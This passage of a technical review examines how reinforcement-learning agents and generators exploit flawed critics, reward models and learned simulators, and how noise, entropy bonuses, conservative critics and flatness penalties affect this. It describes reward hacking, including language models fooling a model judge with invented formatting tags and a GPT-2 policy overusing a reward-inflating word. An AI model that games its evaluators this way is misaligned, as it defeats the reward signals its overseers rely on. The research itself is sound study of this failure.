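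Fujimoto and colleagues tested what each part contributed by adding the parts one at a time to a re-tuned DDPG and removing them one at a time from TD3. The table gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps each. Full TD3 also updates its policy half as often as its critics.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-tuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
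| DDPG with noisy targets | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |
| DDPG with a second critic | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without noisy targets | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without the second critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |

Removing the noise lowered the return by 28% on Hopper and 12% on Walker2d, but by less than 1% on Ant. Removing the second critic lowered it by 44% on both Hopper and Walker2d and by 80% on Ant. The noise helped, but on three of the four robots it mattered much less than the second critic. It may have done little on Ant because the critic's harmful errors there were too broad for noise of 0.2 to blur. This is only a guess, since the experiment did not measure the width of the errors.

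HalfCheetah was the exception. TD3 scored slightly higher there without the second critic, and adding a second critic to DDPG lowered its return by almost a quarter. Overestimation may do little harm on some tasks, or even encourage useful exploration, in which case pessimistic estimates only hinder learning. The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence, because TD3's best scores on Ant had a standard deviation of 1,000 across runs.

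### When no new data arrive

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains only on a fixed set of recorded experience, so no new data can correct the critic's errors. The errors persist, as they do in a frozen reward model, and can still spread from one state to another.

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained SAC offline on HalfCheetah, using data from an expert policy. The actual returns were negative, but the critic predicted positive returns so large that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale. Adding more expert data did not close the gap between predicted and actual returns.

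More data failed to help because an expert repeats much the same actions, so a larger data set still contains little information about other actions. SAC's policy could move to those other actions, where the critic had no data to learn from. Errors of this kind probably cover most of the action range outside the data, which is too broad for action noise to help. The noise may even have done harm, since a policy that must stay random will sample actions the expert never took, and the critic's targets will include the scores for those actions.

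Kumar and colleagues describe how the errors accumulate. Let $\delta$ be the error that the critic's latest round of training adds, and $\zeta_k$ its total error after round $k$. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\;\le\;\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

The maximum runs over every next action, including those missing from the data.

The other experiments used TD3 as the standard algorithm, with five runs per setting. TD3 failed on near-optimal data, despite its second critic and noisy targets, but often did well on data from a completely random policy. A random policy tries every kind of action, so the critic gets some evidence about all of them. Randomness protected the learner here by producing better data, and the learner's own policy did not have to be random.

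Kumar and colleagues restricted the policy to actions that the recorded policy might plausibly have taken, so that offline training would work on focused data. Their method, BEAR, compares small samples of actions from the policy and from the data, and limits the difference between them, measured by the *maximum mean discrepancy*. With only four or five samples, this measure depends mostly on whether the actions fall in the same region and much less on how often each one occurs. The policy can therefore concentrate on the best recorded actions. At test time, BEAR samples several actions and takes the one the critic scores highest.

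BEAR beat TD3 by large margins on a million steps of data from a half-trained policy. It also did well on random and near-optimal data, though its performance sometimes still declined in long runs.

An algorithm that penalised KL divergence from the recorded policy, with an automatically adjusted temperature, usually did no better than copying the data. Replacing BEAR's constraint with a KL constraint also gave worse results on data from a half-trained policy, even after careful tuning. Kumar and colleagues argue that matching the recorded policy's action frequencies is too strict. If the recorded policy was nearly uniform, staying close to it makes the new policy nearly random.

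*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the critic instead of restricting the policy. Besides fitting the usual targets, training pushes scores down for actions that the learned policy takes and up for actions in the data. The effect is easy to calculate for a single state. Let $y(a)$ be the usual target, $\beta$ the recorded policy and $w$ the weight on the extra terms. The critic minimises

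$$w\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(a)]\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\big[(Q(a)-y(a))^2\big],$$

and setting the derivative to zero for each action gives

$$Q(a)=y(a)-w\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right).$$

An action loses $49w$ points if the policy takes it half the time but it makes up only 1% of the data, and it loses nothing if the policy takes it exactly as often as it appears in the data. Averaged over the policy's actions, the correction is never positive, so the method obtains a lower bound on the policy's value.

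The correction resembles the adversary behind the entropy bonus, which lowers the reward of any action the policy takes more often than the reference policy does. SAC's reference policy chooses uniformly among all actions, including those missing from the data. An offline method needs a reference that favors actions the critic has evidence about.

### The entropy bonus in the policy and in the critic

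SAC uses its entropy bonus in two places. The policy update rewards the policy for being random in the current state. The critic's targets also include the policy's entropy in future states, so the critic scores actions higher if they lead to states where the policy will act randomly. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) tests whether both uses are necessary with two variants of SAC. SACLite keeps the bonus in the policy update but removes it from the critic. SACZero keeps it in both places but subtracts the bonus's running average from the critic's targets.

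A chain of five positions illustrates the problem. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only actions of 0.8 or more move it to the right. A uniformly random policy has an entropy of $\log 2$, about 0.69, so at a temperature of 0.2 it receives a bonus of 0.14 per step. The bonus exceeds the loss of 0.05, so the agent does best by never finishing.

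If the agent could collect the difference forever, its discounted score would be about 9, while its true return would be −5. Yu and colleagues call this *reward inflation*. A perfect critic for SAC's objective would give the same scores, so poor critic training is not the cause. But the effect on the task is like exploitation, because the policy's score rises while its true reward falls.

With a fixed temperature, SAC made almost no progress on the chain in nine runs, while SACLite and SACZero learned it. With an adjustable temperature, SAC also learned the task, but more slowly. In a version of the chain where the episode never ends, the bonus applies in every state and favours none, and all three methods did equally well.

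The same thing happened on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot that loses 100 points if it falls. About a million steps into training, SAC's robot was doing the splits and staying still, which let it collect the bonus until the time limit. The bonus shrank to almost nothing soon afterwards, but the robot was still doing the splits at two million steps. SACLite and SACZero got past this stage quickly.

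Over a larger set of tasks, SACLite usually did as well as SAC or better. SAC did much worse on two of four robot-arm tasks and on three of eight tasks from another standard collection, while the two methods differed little on four common locomotion tasks. Of six navigation tasks with a safety limit, SAC learned more slowly on four and had trouble both reaching the goal and keeping within the limit on the other two. Some of these tasks have no early ending that could cause reward inflation. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shrinking bonus keeps changing the critic's targets, or that it distracts from the task.

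Removing the entropy bonus from the critic did not make the policy more fragile either. In a version of Eysenbach and Levine's navigation test, with the obstacle added only after training, SAC averaged 9.46 points over 500 episodes and SACLite averaged 9.68. The maximum without the obstacle was about 10.3. SACLite's policy was still random because the policy update rewarded entropy, and that randomness seems to have been enough to get around the obstacle. The comparison covers one simple task with a correct reward, so it is better evidence about unexpected changes in the environment than about errors in a critic.

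### Tasks that leave no room for noise

The bonus does the most harm where success depends on a few precise actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two decisions. The first action is a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest to a bad one. In the good state, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point, and any other loses 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point.

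The right choice is obviously the good state. But a policy that spreads its actions evenly over the safe window there has an entropy of $\log 0.2=-1.61$, while in the bad state it can act uniformly, with an entropy of $\log 2=0.69$. At a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, SAC's objective gives the two states these values:

$$\text{good: }0.99\,(1-1.61)\approx-0.60\qquad\text{bad: }0.99\,(-1+0.69)\approx-0.30$$

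The bad state has the higher value, and SAC's mean action settled in the middle of the half that leads there. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses score-function gradients, learned to choose the good state. PPO's policy is also random during training, but Zhang and colleagues ran it without an entropy bonus, so nothing stops its noise from shrinking.

The good state regains the higher value once the temperature falls below about 0.87. Removing future entropy from the critic, as SACLite does, would also help, because the critic would then value the good state at about 0.99 and the other at about −0.99. Even at a temperature of 1, a policy that can represent any distribution would then choose the good state 88% of the time, compared with 43% under SAC's full objective.

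Zhang and colleagues prove that such traps can be added to any decision problem, using extra states that leave the truly optimal policy unchanged but make the worst possible policy score highest under SAC's objective. Better exploration or a more accurate critic would not help, because the theorem concerns the exact optimum of the objective.

They then compared SAC, at a fixed temperature of 0.2, with PPO on six control tasks, running each five times. SAC did worse than PPO on a fast vehicle that had to follow a path, a four-rotor drone and a four-legged robot. It did better on a two-link arm, an obstacle course and Hopper. SAC learned quickly on a simplified model of the drone but always failed when it had to control all four rotor speeds. Adjusting the temperature automatically helped on some of the tasks where SAC had failed, but SAC still did not beat PPO on them.

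SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides the entropy bonus, so Zhang and colleagues examined the critics. Alongside SAC's usual critic, they trained a second one on the same data without future entropy. In one state, where the vehicle was about to leave its path, the usual critic gave high scores to a broad region of actions, and the policy, centred on that region, steered the vehicle further away. The second critic gave its highest scores to a small region of actions that would have steered the vehicle back, as PPO had learned to do. SAC's data therefore contained enough information to find the right action, but the entropy bonus obscured it in the usual critic's scores.

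Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a modified SAC that used the second critic's score wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. This mostly corrected the behaviour of both the vehicle and the drone. The researchers do not propose it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics over the whole action range is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

On the obstacle course, the bonus prevented the opposite failure. The agent had to get round a wall to reach its goal, and each step towards the goal earned a reward. PPO moved up to the wall and stayed there. Because it had not sampled the actions that led round the wall, its noise shrank, which made those actions even less likely. SAC kept enough noise to find the way round.

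## What do experiments with learned reward models and simulators show?

Image generators and language models sample their outputs at random but still exploit learned reward models. Several experiments have reduced this exploitation by steering training away from regions where the evaluator's score changes steeply, though none compared this method with adding random noise. Randomness in the evaluator did help in one learned simulator, mostly because it restored uncertainty the simulator should have had.

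### Image generators can learn to ignore their noise

Fine-tuning a diffusion model on a differentiable reward model is about as close as ordinary training comes to a pathwise attack. Each update draws a prompt $c$ and starting noise $x_T$. The gradient of the reward model's score $r$ for the finished picture $x_0$ then passes back through perhaps 50 denoising steps to the generator's weights $\theta$. Training maximises

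$$\mathbb{E}_{c,\;x_T\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[r(x_0(x_T,c;\theta),c)\big],$$

which is an average over random draws, as in an expectation-over-transformation (EOT) attack.

The main methods differ in how much of the denoising the gradient passes through. DRaFT, from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), can restrict the gradient to the last few steps. AlignProp, from *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), randomly chooses how many steps the gradient passes through at each update, because using all of them quickly over-optimised for the reward model and made the generator collapse. ReFL stops the denoising early and estimates the final image in one step.

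Fresh starting noise did not prevent exploitation. In one DRaFT run, the generator lost its variety and settled on a particular high-scoring picture. This happened because the network can learn to ignore the starting noise, and the objective, the average score, can be maximized even if every draw produces the same top-scoring picture for a given prompt.

Adding noise during denoising may not help either. The DRaFT experiments used a sampler that makes no random choices after the starting noise, but a sampler that adds fresh noise along the way performed similarly. That remark was about training in general, and exploitation was not tested. The network can correct for any noise added before its last step, whereas a Gaussian policy cannot correct for its action noise.

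### Steering away from steep rewards

Kim and Sim's remedy for such generators starts from a measure of how sharply the reward model's score falls around a picture:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

They approximate the minimum by taking one step of length $\rho$ against the gradient. For a short step, $S$ is then about $\rho$ times the gradient's length, so it mostly measures how steep the score is.

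Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, with DRaFT on the reward model HPS v2. During training, they tracked $S$ and the scores from two other preference models, PickScore and ImageReward. $S$ had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so pictures tended to get worse by both measures as the reward became steeper. This fits their hypothesis, but the measurements come from successive stages of training, and anything else that changed steadily during training would also correlate with the falling scores. They also chose the one-step version of $S$ because it gave the best correlation.

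RSA-FT trains the generator against small worst-case changes to the picture and to the generator's weights. It makes each change in the direction that lowers the picture's score most, then follows the gradient from there. The table gives the results for AlignProp and for DRTune, which passes the gradient through about a tenth of the denoising steps. Training used HPS as the reward, and the other two scores serve as checks.

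| Method | What RSA-FT perturbs | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp | Nothing | 25.12 | 20.35 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp | Picture | 30.98 | 21.22 | 0.453 |
| AlignProp | Weights | 31.56 | 21.43 | 0.511 |
| AlignProp | Both | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| DRTune | Nothing | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| DRTune | Picture | 35.09 | 21.83 | 0.878 |
| DRTune | Weights | 34.81 | 21.83 | 0.853 |
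| DRTune | Both | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.903 |

AlignProp improved on all three scores, including HPS, the reward model that the generator was exploiting. A remedy that only prevented exploitation should lower that score or leave it unchanged, so some of the gain probably comes from easier optimisation. DRTune gained much less, and either perturbation alone slightly lowered its PickScore. (Another of Kim and Sim's tables gives 1.452 for the last ImageReward score, but their text agrees with 0.903.) Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare pictures, but treat the answers only as supporting evidence.

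Kim and Sim did not test random noise. They mention averaging over Gaussian noise as an alternative and say they chose the one-step minimum for efficiency. Random noise of the same size would probably have had almost no effect. As with the one-step attack, the worst perturbation's advantage over a random one grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and a 512 by 512 picture in three colours has 786,432 inputs. If the score is nearly linear over such a short distance, random noise typically changes it by only about 1/887 as much as the worst perturbation does. Much larger noise might help by smoothing out small-scale variations in the score, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

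### Language models sample every word

A language model samples each *token*, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution, and engineers usually train it with score-function gradients. Neither the random sampling nor this training method has prevented exploitation of learned reward models.

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which a "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and training used a separate, learned one. As the policy moved away from the initial model, the learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning was close to

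$$R(d)=d\,(A-B\log d).$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ depend on the sizes of the reward model and its training set. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d^*=e^{A/B-1}$. The gain falls back to zero at $e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The same experiments covered *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ replies from the initial model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This method doesn't train the policy, so sampling stays as random as before. It still over-optimised, and at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, which shows that selecting among random replies by a flawed score is enough to exploit the score's flaws.

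A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher learned score at a given divergence but brought no measurable improvement in the gold score at that divergence. More recent work suggests that the limit depends on the data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the divergence that the policy may use. Beyond a certain point, moving further from the initial model gains nothing, and each doubling of the data raises that point by only a fixed amount. The formula fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters very well, for best-of-n sampling as well as for a direct reweighting of the policy.

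Token sampling gives little protection because the network controls the probabilities and can make an overrated token almost certain, much as a Gaussian policy can shrink its noise scale. An exploit may also have many chances to appear. If the reward model overrates a phrase and each of 20 sentences independently has a 10% chance of including it, about 88% of replies will contain it.

The blog post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes a small experiment in which a training penalty reduced exploitation of a flawed reward without making the models more random. The reward model scored how positive a text was, from about −0.5 to 0.5, but gave 1.0 to any text containing the word "Nietzsche". The experiment trained 50 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, in the ordinary way and another 50 with a penalty on the most likely next token whenever its expected reward was far above the average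 token's. The ordinary models used the word in 85% of their texts, and the others in 26%. Entropy did not differ significantly between the two groups, and both did about equally well on a version of the reward without the flaw. The test used a single prompt and an artificial flaw.

### Flat optima and accurate reward models

Ackermann and colleagues apply the idea of avoiding steep regions to full-sized training of language models. They subtract a penalty for a large policy gradient:

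$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the average score from the evaluator and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. To follow this objective, they move the weights a tiny distance along the gradient, compute the gradient again, and use the difference between the two gradients. The gradient of $J$ is zero at an exact maximum, so every sharp maximum of $J$ is still a maximum of the penalised objective. The penalty works by influencing the path training takes towards a maximum.

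Ackermann and colleagues argue theoretically that this should keep the reward model accurate. The penalty favours flat maxima, where a small change in the policy's weights reduces the reward only slightly. Their theorem assumes a Gaussian policy with fixed noise, so changing the weights shifts the mean action. A maximum that is flat in the weights is therefore also flat in the actions, as long as the evaluator's slope changes gradually.

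The last step connects flatness to accuracy. Call two actions a sharp pair if they are within a distance $\delta$ of each other but the evaluator's scores for them differ by more than $k$. Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so that it differs by at most $L\delta$ across the pair. If $k$ is larger than $L\delta$, the evaluator must be wrong about the difference. Let $P$ be the probability that two actions sampled from the policy form a sharp pair, and let $g$ be the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. The evaluator's loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

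$$2\,\big(g(k)-g(L\delta)\big)^2\,P.$$

For example, if 10% of pairs are sharp, with $k=2$ and $L\delta=0.5$, the excess is at least 0.013. This bound is weak, since predicting 50% for every pair gives a loss of 0.69.

Action noise weakens the theorem's guarantee. A flat maximum limits the slope of the average score, but the argument depends on a limit on the slope of the evaluator itself. The two slopes can differ by as much as $\beta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert$, where $Z$ is the noise and $\beta$ limits how fast the evaluator's slope changes. With more noise, the evaluator can be steeper even where the average score is flat.

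The theorem does not directly cover language models, because their replies are discrete and have no obvious distance between them. In mathematics, the true reward may itself be sharp, since changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely on experiments.

The most striking experiment trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The evaluator, another language model with 1.5 billion parameters, saw the correct answer and graded each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems solved, and the results when a simple rule checked the answers instead.

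| Training | 0.5 billion parameters, model as judge | 1.5 billion, model as judge | 1.5 billion, rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the larger model ended up far worse than it began. The same training with the rule reached 72.9%, so the judge's errors must have caused the collapse. The smaller model fooled the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. Every run, including the collapsed one, sampled its replies at temperature 0.7, so the ordinary randomness of a language model offered no defence.

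Gradient regularisation clearly helped, but it also gained almost three points when the reward came from the rule instead of the judge. Ackermann and colleagues say that it keeps training from focusing too much on the easily earned reward for correct formatting. They trained the smaller model three times but give no spread for the larger one. They also didn't tune the weight of the KL penalty for this task, so a better setting might narrow the gap.

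A second set of experiments used reward models fitted to preferences about replies to general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, compared the trained models' replies with reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons after unregularised training, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. GPT-4.1 Nano had also supplied the preferences for training, so any biases it had would have gone unnoticed.

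Ackermann and colleagues also tested *reference resets*, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace its reference model with the current policy. On a summarisation task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by a larger reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. The gradient spiked after each reset, but once the score had levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error all fell together. This joint fall supports the link between flatness and accuracy more directly than the final scores do. Resets beat gradient regularisation by 42.4% to 40.2% in one of three repeats of the general-instruction experiment, the one with the most accurate reward model.

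All this evidence concerns sharp errors. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might lead training towards a flat but wrong maximum, where a small gradient would be a misleading sign of safety. They saw no such case and know of no evaluator with this flaw, but an evaluator that gave every long answer the same undeserved bonus would have it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models trained on preferences without a separate reward model do learn to rely on length. Correcting the objective for length did not stop the over-optimisation in that study and may have made it worse.

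### Training uses up the randomness

Even if sampling gave some protection at first, training tends to remove it. Suppose a policy chooses among whole replies with probabilities $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{z_i}$, and training adjusts the values $z_i$. The gradient of the average reward $J$ with respect to $z_i$ is $\pi_i(R_i-J)$. Take a common reply and a rare one that are both correct and both earn a reward of 1. A step of size $\eta$ changes the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities by

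$$\eta\,(1-J)\,(\pi_{\text{common}}-\pi_{\text{rare}}),$$

which is positive until every reply is correct. The common reply pulls ahead although the rare one is just as good.

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) studies this narrowing in models trained on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. It measures variety by whether at least one of up to 256 sampled replies is correct. Trained models did better than the original on the first try, but with many tries the original caught up or overtook them. Across five test sets, only the original model could solve 6.3% of the problems, and only the model given ordinary training could solve another 5.4%.

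Every few steps, their remedy uses the gradient computed at slightly worsened weights, much like the weight perturbation in RSA-FT. It reduced the loss to 2.8% and raised the gain to 6.3%. The average success rate over 256 tries rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, with overlapping margins of error, while the rate on the first try fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. On a programming task, the rate over 256 tries was 91.5% before training, 85.6% after ordinary training and 89.6% with the remedy.

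The checks in these experiments were reliable, so the policies had no flaw to exploit as they narrowed. With a flawed evaluator, the same narrowing would concentrate a policy on overrated replies and remove the randomness that might have reduced the error's effect.

An entropy bonus is the usual way to keep a policy random, but its weight is hard to set. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, point out that the weight affects the spread of actions only indirectly, and that the right value depends on the size of the rewards and the number of action dimensions. They instead put a floor under the noise scale of simulated robots:

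$$\sigma\ge\sigma_0\,(1-G)$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the initial floor, and $G$ is the share of the best possible score that the robot has reached so far. Setting the floor this way generally made learning faster and more stable. Yan and colleagues treat premature narrowing as a separate problem from reward hacking. The distinction matters because if $G$ came from a learned reward model, a successful exploit would raise it, and the floor would drop just when the policy needed more noise.

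Entropy bonuses have a further problem in language models, because they reward nonsense as well as useful variety. Choosing evenly between two equally good words at one position in four adds about 0.17 nats to a model's average entropy per token. Replacing 1% of its tokens with random ones from a vocabulary of 100,000 adds about the same amount, and puts about five random tokens into a 500-token reply.

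### More noise in a learned simulator

A learned simulator can also serve as the evaluator. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. The network predicted a probability distribution for a compressed version of the next frame, and whether the player would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely inside this simulator, rewarding it for each time step it survived.

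The search method, CMA-ES, tries many versions of the controller and uses only their scores, so it found the simulator's flaws without any gradient. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from forming fireballs, a trick that doesn't work in the real game. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) remarks in retelling the case, an agent trained in a learned world optimises against the quirks of a neural network.

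Ha and Schmidhuber could make the simulator more random by raising its sampling temperature, which made unlikely next frames more common. This temperature is separate from the weight on an entropy bonus. At a temperature of 1.0, the simulator sampled from the distribution it had learned. The table shows the average survival times of controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Simulator temperature | Time steps in the simulator | Time steps in the real game |
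|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the limit of 2,100 steps in the simulator but did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which lasted 210 steps. The almost deterministic simulator hardly ever produced fireballs, so surviving in it required no skill. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), concludes that a higher temperature helps prevent the controller from exploiting the simulator's imperfections.

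Most of the improvement in the real game came from raising the temperature to 1.0, which added no artificial noise and only restored the uncertainty the simulator had learned from the game. Raising it further to 1.15 did add noise, and the real score rose by another 224 steps. This second gain is much less certain because the standard deviation across games was above 500 steps at both temperatures. At 1.30, the simulator had become so difficult that the real score fell again. Finding the best temperature also required tests in the real game, and a designer with only a learned reward model cannot run such a test.

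### Averages and worst cases

Raising the temperature helped because it changed the average that the controller was maximising. The same reasoning applies to any evaluator $f_\omega$ that uses a random draw $\omega$, as long as the draw is independent of the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f_\omega(s,a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\bar f(s,a)\big],\qquad \bar f(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[f_\omega(s,a)\big]$$

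The policy in effect trains on $\bar f$, which is the same for every draw. As with the randomised classifiers, the unpredictability of individual draws mostly averages out over many updates.

One of the DRaFT experiments put randomness in the evaluator by switching off many of the reward model's units at random. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that this *reward dropout* fails because it still maximises a reward, though a different one. The paper uses "reward hacking" to mean a loss of variety, and proves that maximising an expected reward without restriction causes this loss even if the reward has no flaws. The proof does not rule out that the reward averaged over dropout has fewer errors than the original.

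Suppose one of three reward models overrates a reply by 9 points and the other two score it correctly. If training picks one of the three at random for each update, the reply's score is 3 points too high on average. If training always uses the lowest of the three scores, the score is correct. Neither method removes an error that all three models share.

Taking the worst case over nearby outputs, as RSA-FT does, also gives the policy a fixed function to maximize, but a narrow error can't score well under this function, however high its peak. In the earlier example, actions run from 0 to 10, a good region of length 2 scores 2, and a false spike of length 0.1 scores 10. Random noise of width 0.2 leaves the spike with an average of 5, which still beats the good region. If each action instead gets the lowest score within a distance of 0.1, the spike scores 0 whatever its height, and the middle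 of the good region still scores 2.

The exact minimum is harder to compute than this example suggests. The gradient is zero on the flat top of the spike, so a one-step approximation would find no lower score nearby. The worst-case rule would also remove a narrow peak whose high score was correct, because it depends only on the peak's width. With a distance of 0.6, it removes an error of width 1 and keeps the good region, but no distance can remove an error wider than the good region without also removing the good region.
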